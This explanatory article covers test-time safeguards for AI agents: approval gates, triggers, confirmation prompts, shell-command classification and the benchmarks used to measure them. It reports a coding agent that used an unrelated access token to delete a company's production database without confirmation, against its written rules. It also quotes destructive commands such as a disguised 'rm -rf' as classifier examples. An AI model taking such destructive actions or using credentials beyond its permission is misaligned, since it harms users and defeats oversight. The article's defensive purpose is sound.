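# Test-time safeguards for AI agents before state-changing actions: verification gates, targeted reflection and context cleaning

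## Agents, state-changing actions and how success is scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can query a database, run a command or edit a file, read the result and carry on until it finishes the task. Some steps only gather information. Others change something outside the conversation, and a wrong change can do damage that later messages can't repair. Test-time safeguards are measures that developers apply while the agent works, without changing the model itself. They include checks that an action must pass before it takes effect, short reminders of the rules just before the action, and the removal of stale material from the text the model reads.

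### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single `volumeDelete` request. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted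 deletions. The whole sequence took nine seconds, with no request for a person to confirm.

The volume held both the live data and its backups. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, while its customers reconstructed bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as people arrived to collect cars. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that Crane confirmed the data's recovery on the following Monday.

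Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's interface processed it as it would have processed a request from a deployment script. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, but Railway added such a window for deletions requested directly by a program only after the incident. Crane says that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick.

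The agent had been given written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the principles it had violated, and press coverage emphasized this "confession". It is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible from the transcript. The rule it quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive *git* commands (git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though the deletion went against its purpose. Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and do not constrain a model. Similar reports have followed, including one in *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

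### The agent loop

Almost every agent runs on the same short cycle:

1. The *harness*, the program around the model, sends the model the history so far: its instructions, the user's messages, and earlier tool calls with their results.
2. The model generates a message, which may contain text for the user, a proposed tool call, or both. A tool call is itself just text in a fixed format, for instance the name `cancel_reservation` followed by a reservation number.
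3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the message and the tool's result to the history, and the cycle starts again.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes one such safeguard, writes the second step as $m \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, meaning that the model $\pi$ draws a message $m$ given the history $h_t$ at step $t$. Nothing outside the conversation has changed at that point, so the harness can still discard a proposed deletion and call the model once more. After the third step has run, the damage from a wrong action depends on whether anyone can reverse it. According to the same paper, many harnesses nevertheless execute a call as soon as the model produces it.

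The safeguards work in and around this gap. A *gate* is a check between the second and third steps that a proposed action must pass before the harness runs it. A *trigger* is the rule that determines which proposals the gate examines. *Targeted reflection* inserts a short reminder or review of the relevant rules just before a state-changing action. *Context cleaning* works on the first step by removing, summarizing or selecting parts of the history before the model reads it. In the PocketOS case, a gate in the harness could have held back the request if its trigger had classified a general-purpose web command as a deletion.

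In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) combined all of these measures in one system, which they call "model-agnostic, gradient-free, test-time". (Two unrelated 2026 papers, on a benchmark for coding agents and an attack on robot models, also use the name SABER.) *Test-time* means that the safeguard operates while the agent is handling a task, not during training. *Gradient-free* means that nobody updates the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts by following gradients. *Model-agnostic* means that the safeguard needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer can put it around any model that reads and writes text, including one rented from another company, though not every model will necessarily benefit. The main model stays unchanged, and a second, auxiliary model does the checking, reminding and cleaning.

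### Kinds of action, failure and tool

A *read action*, such as looking up a reservation or searching a folder, gathers information without changing the environment. A *state-changing action* changes the environment, for example by canceling a booking, issuing a refund or deleting a file. Papers also call this a "mutating action" or a "write".

If a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy makes non-cancellable, the agent should look up the reservation, check the fare, booking time, insurance and any segments already flown against the policy, and decline. But the model might skip the policy check and propose `cancel_reservation`. In the simulated airline studied in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the tool checks that the reservation exists, but not the fare rules, and then marks it as cancelled. The history shows a success,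 the model tells the passenger that the cancellation went through, and an operator who reads the transcript sees nothing odd, even though the database is now wrong. This is a *silent failure*, an action that takes effect wrongly and raises no error. Most of the failures counted in the paper were silent. A tool that carries out any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids, is a *permissive tool*.

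Now suppose the airline's programmers had built the fare rules into the tool. The tool would reject the same mistaken proposal with an error message and leave the reservation unchanged. The failure is then *loud*, because the model reads the error on its next turn and can explain the refusal to the passenger. A tool that rejects calls that break the policy is a *self-enforcing tool*. Reddy and colleagues found this design in the same benchmark's retail shop, where the cancellation tool accepts only pending orders and valid reasons.

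A single tool can be self-enforcing for one rule and permissive for another. The airline's tool rejects a reservation number that does not exist but accepts a forbidden fare. Railway's `volumeDelete` checked the token but not the purpose. Railway's documentation now also lists a command that deletes files on a volume but will not run when an AI agent invokes it, which is a blunt form of self-enforcement.

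A gate would have much less to do if every tool enforced the rules itself. But the company that deploys an agent often does not own the tools the agent calls. Some rules also depend on facts that no tool can check because they are found only in the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation or agreed to the fee.

### How the benchmarks work

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from τ-bench and the tests that followed it. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced τ-bench in June 2024. Each task has a customer with an identity and preferences, an instruction that states what the customer wants, and a database of accounts and orders (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The agent has tools for reading and changing the database and a written policy to follow. A second language model, called the *user simulator*, plays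 the customer and reveals the customer's goal only during the conversation.

A program scores each run by its end result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes a rule under which a run succeeds if the final database is identical to a reference outcome and the agent's replies contain the information the task requires, which the program checks by string matching. The original version had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

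This rule inherently gives state-changing actions more weight than lookups. An agent can look up the same reservation four times without affecting its score, because the database stays the same, but one surplus cancellation fails the task. The rule also suits the study of gates because it penalizes both kinds of error. If a gate allows a forbidden cancellation, the database ends up wrong. It also ends up wrong after a *false block*, the refusal of a correct action, unless the agent later makes the same change. However, the score is reliable only if the reference is correct, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in τ-bench's reference.

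τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent must talk the customer through steps on the customer's own phone, and the typical failure there is to give up too early. It has 114 tasks in the version that most studies use.

The multi-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, contains 800 entries in four equal groups: ordinary tasks, tasks where a needed function is missing, tasks where a needed detail is missing, and tasks with very long inputs. It has no written policy, and the user's turns are fixed in advance, so a safeguard that asks the user to confirm an action cannot get a real answer. An entry counts as solved only if the state and the response match the reference after every turn.

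In SWE-bench Verified, the environment is a code repository. The agent receives a description of a bug in an open-source Python project, edits the files, and succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. The state-changing actions are mostly file edits, which the agent can correct before it submits its work, so a wrong step does less harm than a wrong cancellation in the airline environment.

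Scoring only the final outcome can hide invalid actions along the way. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this by replaying each agent's tool calls in order and recording the first one that the environment could not validly execute, for example because a precondition did not hold. On a sample of 200 BFCL tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working from an unchecked plan, reached the right final outcome 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were valid from start to finish. In the other successful runs, the agent recovered after making an invalid call. Such errors are harmless in a simulator but may not be when each call moves money.

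### pass^k and pass@k

Agents are erratic. The same model on the same task may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so studies repeat each task and report one of two summaries. *pass^k* is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does, each averaged over tasks. For a task that an agent has attempted n times with c successes, the estimates are

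$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Take 3 successes in 5 runs, with k = 2. There are $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ possible pairs of runs. Three of them consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Simply squaring the success rate would give 0.36 in place of 0.3. That shortcut overstates the chance on average, because it includes "pairs" in which a run is matched with itself.

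With k = 1 both formulas give the ordinary success rate, 0.6 here. For larger k they give different results, and the size of the gap depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^5 of 60%, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^5 of about 8%. Real agents fall in between. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of single runs and solved 8.0% of tasks, four out of fifty, in all five runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.2% of them in all five. So it could do a few tasks reliably and many more only some of the time.

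pass@k suits work in which someone can try several times and keep the best result, such as a program that tests can check. For a cancellation or a deletion, pass^k is the better guide. The agent acts once on the live database, and after a silent failure nothing tells the operator to try again. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If a safeguard lifts one task from two successes in three runs to three, and drops another from one success to none, pass^3 rises and pass@3 falls.

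### Versions and scores in late 2026

Sierra released τ³-bench, the current version of its test, in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it corrects the airline, retail and telecom tasks, partly based on an audit by Amazon, and adds voice conversations and a banking domain. In banking, the agent gets no policy up front and has to find the rules in 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used release 1.0.1 of the benchmark, with 97 banking tasks and GPT-5.2 as the customer, as on the public leaderboard. Rezaeian and colleagues used the same release for airline and retail. Among the safeguard studies, Reddy and colleagues and *Think Before You Act* both used the earlier τ²-bench, with the older GPT-4.1 as the customer.

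Strong models now do well on most of these tests in single runs. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Banking was much harder. The best model solved about 25% of the tasks at release, and a Sierra post that covers Claude Opus 4.7 still put the headroom at about 63 points.

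OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks in November 2026, with 80.0%, on its *τ²-Bench* page. Another snapshot of OpenRouter's table, the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* (2026), had Claude Fable 5 at 79.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 78.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. These models differ widely in age but score within two points of each other, so the test probably no longer distinguishes between them. OpenRouter itself uses it to compare providers rather than models.

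Scores from different harnesses are not comparable, and the gap can be very large. *Think Before You Act* reports that, without any safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.5% of the telecom tasks in all three runs (pass^3), and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 solved 74.6%. The stricter measure cannot explain a score as low as 39.5%. An agent that succeeds in 99.3% of single runs can fail at least one run in three on no more than 2.1% of tasks, so its pass^3 would be about 98% or better. The set-up must account for the rest of the gap, perhaps including the cap of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on each of the model's outputs. It is still fair to compare the same model with and without a safeguard inside one harness. But a baseline that low leaves a lot of room for improvement, and some of the safeguard's gain may come from fixing weaknesses that a better harness would not have had.

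## Which actions to check, and why they decide most outcomes

A gate that checked every step, including harmless lookups, would slow an agent down, so a developer has to decide which proposed actions to check. Cuadron and colleagues chose actions that change state and supported the choice with a statistical analysis of agents' runs on τ-bench. The choice is sensible, but part of the statistical support follows from how the benchmark scores runs.

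### Decisive deviations

The analysis starts by comparing two runs of the same task. The reference run τ* succeeded. The candidate run τ′ matches it up to step t, where it takes an action that the reference did not take. If the candidate goes on to fail, Cuadron and colleagues call this first divergence a *decisive deviation*. If Z is 0 for a successful run and 1 for a failed one, the definition amounts to

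$$\Delta_t^{+}=\bigl(1-Z(\tau^\star)\bigr)\cdot Z(\tau')$$

which equals 1 only when the reference succeeded and the candidate failed.

Their hypothesis is that a decisive deviation is much more likely when the added action changes state than when it only reads.

The formula is weaker than the word "decisive" suggests, because it depends only on how the two runs ended. Suppose a candidate run opens with a harmless extra lookup and cancels the wrong booking ten steps later. The lookup counts as the decisive deviation because it is the first divergence, even though the cancellation caused the failure. To test whether a step caused the failure, an experimenter would have to restore the environment to just before that step, substitute the reference action, and let the agent continue from there several times.

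### The regression

To test the hypothesis across many runs, Cuadron and colleagues ignored the position of the divergence and counted actions. Let M be the number of state-changing actions in a run and N the number of all other actions. A run's distance from the reference is the absolute difference in each count:

$$d_{\text{mut}}=|M(\tau')-M(\tau^\star)|, \qquad d_{\text{non}}=|N(\tau')-N(\tau^\star)|$$

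If the reference makes three lookups, one cancellation and one booking, then a run with five lookups, two cancellations and one booking has a state-changing distance of 1 and a read distance of 2.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability of success p to both distances at once:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{mut}}\,d_{\text{mut}}+\beta_{\text{non}}\,d_{\text{non}}$$

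The quantity p/(1−p) is the odds of success. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds change when that coefficient's distance grows by one and the other distance stays the same. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio near 0 means success becomes very unlikely. The table gives the ratios for OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all models from 2025. It also converts each ratio into the chance of success after one added unit of distance, for a run that started at 50%.

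| Model | Domain | Runs | Odds ratio, state-changing | 50% becomes | Odds ratio, read | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 690 | 0.35 | 26% | 0.99 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 297 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 345 | 0.45 | 31% | 0.98 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 297 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 690 | 0.08 | 7% | 0.91 | 48% |
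| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 297 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.81 | 45% |

The ratios multiply odds, so they must be converted to show the change in probability. A 50% chance means odds of 1. GPT-5's airline ratio of 0.13 lowers those odds to 0.13, which is a probability of about 12% (0.13/1.13). For a run that started with an 80% chance, the same ratio lowers the odds from 4 to 0.52, a probability of 34%. The read ratio of 0.96 lowers a 50% chance to 49%.

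The figures here come from the paper's table, which does not always match its text. The abstract and introduction swap the two domains. The introduction gives the drop in odds for each state-changing deviation as 55 to 92% in Airline and 87 to 96% in Retail, but the table reverses these ranges. The introduction also puts every read effect below 10%, although two airline rows in the table show 11% and 19%. A later passage gives 57 to 82% for state-changing actions, which fits neither domain.

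State-changing actions made up only 14 to 18% of all steps. Cuadron and colleagues concluded that a safeguard can skip most steps in a run and still cover those where failures are concentrated.

### How much the regression proves

τ-bench scores the final database, so a wrong number of writes is almost a failure by definition, while an extra lookup cannot fail a task by itself. The regression would therefore probably have shown a wide gap between writes and lookups even if agents did all their bad reasoning while reading.

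The ratios are presumably not closer to zero because a later write can undo an earlier one, and a tool can reject an extra call. Rejected calls might explain why the ratios for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking are much milder in Retail, where the tools enforce more of the policy.

Comparing the ratios for one read and one write also exaggerates the contrast, because one extra lookup departs much less from the reference than one extra cancellation. In Qwen3-Thinking's airline runs, 15.5% of steps changed state, so the model took about five and a half other steps for every write. Five and a half units of read distance multiply the odds of success by about 0.53, compared with 0.09 for a single write. The gap is still large, but reads no longer look "nearly harmless", which is how Cuadron and colleagues describe them. Even so, the extra lookups may well result from a run going wrong rather than cause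 it to fail.

The distance measure also misses some failures because it compares only action counts, not what the actions did. An agent that cancels one reservation when it should have cancelled another has a distance of zero but still fails. The measure also treats missing and surplus writes the same way, though they call for different safeguards. A gate can block a surplus cancellation, but it can't check a necessary write that the agent never proposes.

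The regression also doesn't show that a check would prevent the failures. A gate that blocks a forbidden cancellation prevents the damage, but the customer may have needed a different change that the agent still has to find. The mistake also often begins earlier. If an agent cancels without looking up the fare, its error was skipping the lookup, and a gate that sees only the cancellation may lack the information needed to catch it. Finding out whether gating raises the success rate requires experiments with and without the safeguard, and Cuadron and colleagues reported higher scores with it in most of theirs.

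A better argument for gating writes is that they can be hard to undo, and it doesn't depend on the regression. An agent that misreads a booking can read it again, but one that has issued a refund may be unable to get the money back. A check just before the write is the last chance to catch earlier mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

### Fixed lists, labels and classifiers

The simplest way to decide which actions to check is to keep a fixed list of write tools. *Think Before You Act* used such a list in τ²-bench, where the airline and telecom domains have six write tools each. A list takes almost no compute and always flags the same tools. It works when the same team chooses all the tools and keeps the list up to date.

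Many agents connect to tools that their developers have never seen, so someone has to guess from names and descriptions which ones are dangerous. These guesses can miss most of the dangerous tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched published source code for destructive tools, meaning tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Their program looked for verbs such as "delete" or "transfer" in a tool's name, warnings in its description and a few other clues. The 40 repositories that they audited in full contained 319 destructive tools. The program found 188 of these in the source but flagged only 54 as destructive. They built it to draw a sample, not to guard an agent, but a trigger that relies on keywords would use much the same clues.

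Tool developers are better placed to classify their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers, lets them attach true-or-false hints to each tool. The standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains four. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool as leaving its environment unmodified. `destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from those that only add. The other two indicate whether a call is safe to repeat and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the hints are missing, the defaults are that the tool writes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

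These cautious defaults matter because the hints are often missing. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% had no hints. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and included hints for all of them. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports 58.8% for a smaller sample of 2,766 tools, in which 72 servers included hints for all their tools and 122 included none. Missing hints are therefore evidence of how the server's programmers work, but tell us almost nothing about the tool.

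Most programs that run agents ignore the labels. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to a tool call under default settings in 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing because the program either always asked the user for approval or never did. They then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%.

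That rule would add many needless prompts. Among tools that the keyword search flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. This error matters most for a trigger, because a false "read-only" label switches the gate off. The MCP blog warns that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so a harness should treat hints from untrusted servers as unreliable.

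The last option is to have a model classify each proposed action. In Cuadron and colleagues' system, the auxiliary model first checks whether a candidate action changes state. A model can handle unlisted tools and take each call's arguments into account. However, this requires an extra model call at every step, and the model's only information about the tool is usually its description.

Tool descriptions can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most of these tools did less than their descriptions promised, or something different. About a quarter, or 2.5% of all the tools, had undeclared side effects such as writing data, sending it elsewhere or consuming a lot of resources. In the paper's opening example, a tool described as a weather query also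 saves the city to the user's history and updates the user's profile. A classifier that reads only the description would mislabel this as a read action.

### Shell commands

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell, the text interface of an operating system. The harness treats the shell as a single tool, but it can do almost anything, so the trigger has to classify each command rather than the tool. A common solution is to sort commands into three groups. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set-up that runs commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `git status` without approval, automatically refuses `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push`, and requires approval for everything else.

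A small addition can turn a command listed as a read into a write. `cat notes.txt` prints a file, but `cat notes.txt > plan.txt` overwrites `plan.txt`. `git branch`, also on the list, normally shows a project's branches but deletes one when followed by `-D` and a name. A harness that matches only a command's first words would treat that deletion as a read.

Even `git status`, which reports which files have changed, is only conditionally safe. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) allows such a command to run without a prompt only if

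- no option points git to a different folder or configuration;
- the same command does not also change directory;
- the command does not first create git's own storage files; and
- neither the folder nor its parents contain the files of a bare repository or a link to a store that nobody has verified.

Without these conditions, a repository could make a supposedly read-only command run one of the repository's own programs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* offers a rule of thumb that the harness should skip approval only if it parses every character exactly as the shell will. The paper says its own harness does not yet meet this standard, and that parsing this strictly produces more approval requests for odd but harmless commands.

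Disguised commands make pattern matching harder still. The line `r=rm; $r -rf /` deletes everything it can reach but does not contain the text `rm -rf`. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) expands such tricks before applying 170 rules. On Yang's own benchmark of 300 scenarios, the system reached the right verdict (allow, warn, block or send for review) 95.0% of the time but assigned the right level of risk only 73.7% of the time. The second figure matters to a developer who wants stricter checks for riskier commands.

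Reading a proposed command carefully is not enough when its effect depends on something outside the text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes the products of an earlier build and builds the program again. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. The same command could delete a folder of build products in one workspace, and the source code and the project's whole history in another.

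Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a safe version that had the same request, files and command but harmless code in the tool. A language model that approved or blocked commands after reading the full conversation blocked the command needed to complete the task in 61.8% of the safe versions. When the same model also predicted the command's effects from the files it referred to, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 3.9%, but false blocks stayed at 61.8% because the model was still too uncertain to approve more of the harmless commands.

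Their solution is to run the command before the approver decides. The harness takes a snapshot of a sealed container, runs the command inside it and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver objects, the harness restores the snapshot. False blocks dropped to 1.0%, with harm at 7.8%. These results show that observing a command's effects can separate cases that look identical as text. However, the tasks deliberately hide the damage inside tools, so the rates do not measure how often such damage occurs in ordinary projects.

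### Reversibility

This method works because a container can be restored to an earlier state. The harness has to decide whether to allow a payment or an email before it is sent, because neither can be reversed. A trigger based only on whether an action changes state would treat reversible and irreversible actions alike, and it would become less selective as more of agents' actions change state. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein in which tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Cuadron and colleagues measured their figure of one step in six in simulated customer service, so it may be a poor guide to other work.

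A developer could reserve the gate for changes that are hard to undo and let the rest run with an undo option. But reversibility depends on more than the name of the action. When PocketOS lost its data, Railway's undo window did not yet cover deletions sent directly by a program. People also disagree about what counts as irreversible. When Yao and colleagues had two human annotators check their labels, the annotators rejected the label "destructive" for five of the 56 tools they were sure about. They judged each of the five actions, such as renaming a project, to be reversible or harmless.

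Actions that are acceptable individually can together have an irreversible result. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A gate that checked each booking separately against the budget would have passed both.

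Trofimov and Novikov also argue that no single scale runs from reversible to irreversible. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but adding one to a counter twice raises it by two, so a repeated call can need a check even when the first one did not. Two additions give the same total in either order, while the result of a deletion and an edit may depend on which comes first. An undo can also come too late. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have acted on it, and the agent cannot undo what the supplier did.

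*Cordon* (2026) builds the distinction into the harness. It lets the agent change local files and data freely, because those changes can be discarded, but holds outgoing effects until the whole sequence has passed its checks. Holding them is not always possible, since an agent negotiating a price, for example, has to send an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

Some harmful calls change nothing in the user's own systems. In an example constructed by Shi and colleagues, a file search also uploads the search terms to an outside server. The local files stay the same, but nobody can undo the disclosure. A trigger that checks only for changes to the user's data would miss this call, which is one reason to treat tools that reach outside systems as a separate risk.

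### When the agent gives up

An agent can also fail by stopping too soon, as often happens in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. It tells the customer that nothing more can be done, or transfers the call to a person, when there are still repairs to try. The missing repair would count as a state-changing deviation in Cuadron and colleagues' regression, but a gate on write tools would never be triggered because the agent doesn't attempt the repair.

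Catching this failure requires a check that triggers when the agent decides to stop. *Think Before You Act* triggers one when the agent makes a transfer or sends a message giving up on the task. *MENTOR* (2026) triggers one when the agent makes the call to declare itself `done`. The harness refuses that call while required duties are unfinished, up to a preset limit on the number of calls that keeps the agent from running forever.

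Stopping is often correct, though. An airline agent should refuse to cancel a non-cancellable ticket, and it should hand some requests to a person. *Think Before You Act* turned off its hand-off check for the airline tasks because, in offline tests, the check flagged 26% of the hand-offs in runs that had otherwise solved the task.

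## Asking the user to confirm an action

Once a trigger has flagged an action, the harness can most simply check whether the action is right by asking the user. This check is the core of Cuadron and colleagues' system, and many commercial agents have a version of it. It can catch a mistake only if the user reads the question and is able to recognize the mistake.

### How SABER's gate works

SABER lets read actions run immediately. For a state-changing action, the auxiliary model restates the tool call in plain language, with the main preconditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm. The harness adds the answer to the history and runs the main model again, and the model either issues the tool call or revises it. Cuadron and colleagues expect this to interrupt the user in about one turn in six.

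In one τ-bench airline task, a passenger wants to move a four-flight trip to new dates and charge the fare difference to a particular card. Suppose the passenger has two cards on file, and the agent finds the right flights but enters the wrong card. The benchmark's tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but both cards are in it, so without a gate the charge goes through unnoticed and the run fails. A gate would first show the passenger a message such as "This will move all four flights and charge the difference to your Mastercard ending in 4410. Shall I go ahead?" The passenger would then name the other card, the main model would issue a corrected call, and the harness would run it.

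The question must be specific enough for the passenger to notice a mistake. The call contains only an identifier such as `credit_card_7434610`, but people know their cards by brand and last digits, so the auxiliary model must find those in the profile that the agent looked up earlier. If the model writes only "your credit card", the passenger can't tell which card will be charged. The model could also name the card the passenger asked for when the call contains the other one, and the passenger would then approve the mistake. Using ordinary code to copy the card, dates and amount from the call into a template would reduce that risk.

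After the user answers, the next action runs without another check. Cuadron and colleagues see this as protection against stalling, because repeated rejections can't hold up the agent. But after a rejection, the model is rewriting a call it just got wrong. If it fixes the card and gets a date wrong, the harness books the wrong date. Even a "yes" is not fully safe, since the main model generates the call again after the answer, and nothing in the described workflow compares the new call with the approved one. A stricter harness would store the proposed call, run exactly that call after a "yes", and ask again about any changed version, up to a set number of times.

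### What users can and cannot correct

Users know best what they want, so they can point out that they meant a different reservation or would rather pay by gift card. They can also change their minds once they hear what an action involves. In an example from Sierra's τ-bench paper, a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and the passenger decides only to cancel. If the agent had gone ahead without asking, it would have bought a ticket the passenger didn't want.

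Users know much less about the policy. In another of Sierra's examples, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, though that exchange can include several items. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, described the keyboard exchange accurately and asked for confirmation, and the customer agreed without knowing the rule. When the agent then tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool rejected the request. Asking for confirmation would have helped only if the agent had mentioned the rule, for instance by asking whether the keyboard was the only item to exchange. SABER's summaries are supposed to include preconditions, but the auxiliary model still has to identify which ones matter.

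Users can even miss errors about their own preferences. A third customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent failed to find the right lamp in the shop's inventory and recommended another, which the customer approved without checking its features. Customers in τ-bench can't see the results of the agent's tool calls, so this one had no list of lamps to compare.

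Sierra's analysis of 36 failed retail runs where GPT-4o was at fault gives a rough idea of how much confirmation could fix. About 55% of the failures involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. Wrong decisions made up 25%, typically because the agent misunderstood or ignored the shop's rules, and unfinished jobs made up 19%. A well-written confirmation question could expose many of the wrong details, but it would help less with broken rules and not at all with changes the agent never proposes. Confirmation can also fail when the agent has given wrong information, since a customer who has heard the wrong price may agree to an exchange because of it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the proportions may differ for current models.

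Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't protect an airline when the user's interests conflict with its policy. A passenger with a non-cancellable ticket will confirm its cancellation, and so will one who lied to the agent to get the cancellation.

### What the gate adds to the written policy

τ-bench's policies already require agents to ask. In both the airline and the shop, the agent must list the details of any action that updates the database and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The description of the retail exchange tool repeats the instruction. Cuadron and colleagues were therefore comparing an agent that had been told to ask with one that could not avoid it.

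The benchmark scores only the end result, so an agent can skip asking for confirmation without losing points. Sierra acknowledges that a run can count as a success even if the agent returned an item without asking. The gate prevents the agent from skipping the question. It also bases the question on the actual tool call, so it can catch an agent that promises to charge one card and then tries to charge the other. The drawback is that an agent that follows the policy will already have asked, so the customer may have to answer the same question twice.

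Adding the gate raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%, but this doesn't show how much the user's answers contributed. The gate also stops the main model just before a write and makes it generate the action again with a summary of its proposal in view. This second look alone might prevent some errors. An experimenter could test this by running the same gate with a user who always answers "yes".

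### The simulated customer

All the evidence for SABER's gate comes from τ-bench, because SWE-bench has no user to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer in every run. In the runs that tested it as the agent, it was also the auxiliary model.

Sierra wrote the simulator's instructions so that only one final database would be correct, and revised them after trial runs. When the gate asks about a card, the simulator can therefore check the question against instructions that come close to specifying the correct answer. It also replies every time, no matter how often it is asked.

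Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions for the simulated user too vague, for example because they mentioned "the credit card" when the customer had two. Their corrected version of the benchmark added the missing details, which made the scoring fairer but also gave the simulated user more information with which to correct the agent.

At least one of the original tasks gives a built-in advantage to a gate that requires the agent to ask for confirmation. The customer with the desk lamp also wants to exchange a water bottle, but is instructed to exchange only the lamp if the agent asks for confirmation. The reference outcome contains only the lamp exchange, so an agent that never asks will probably exchange both items and fail.

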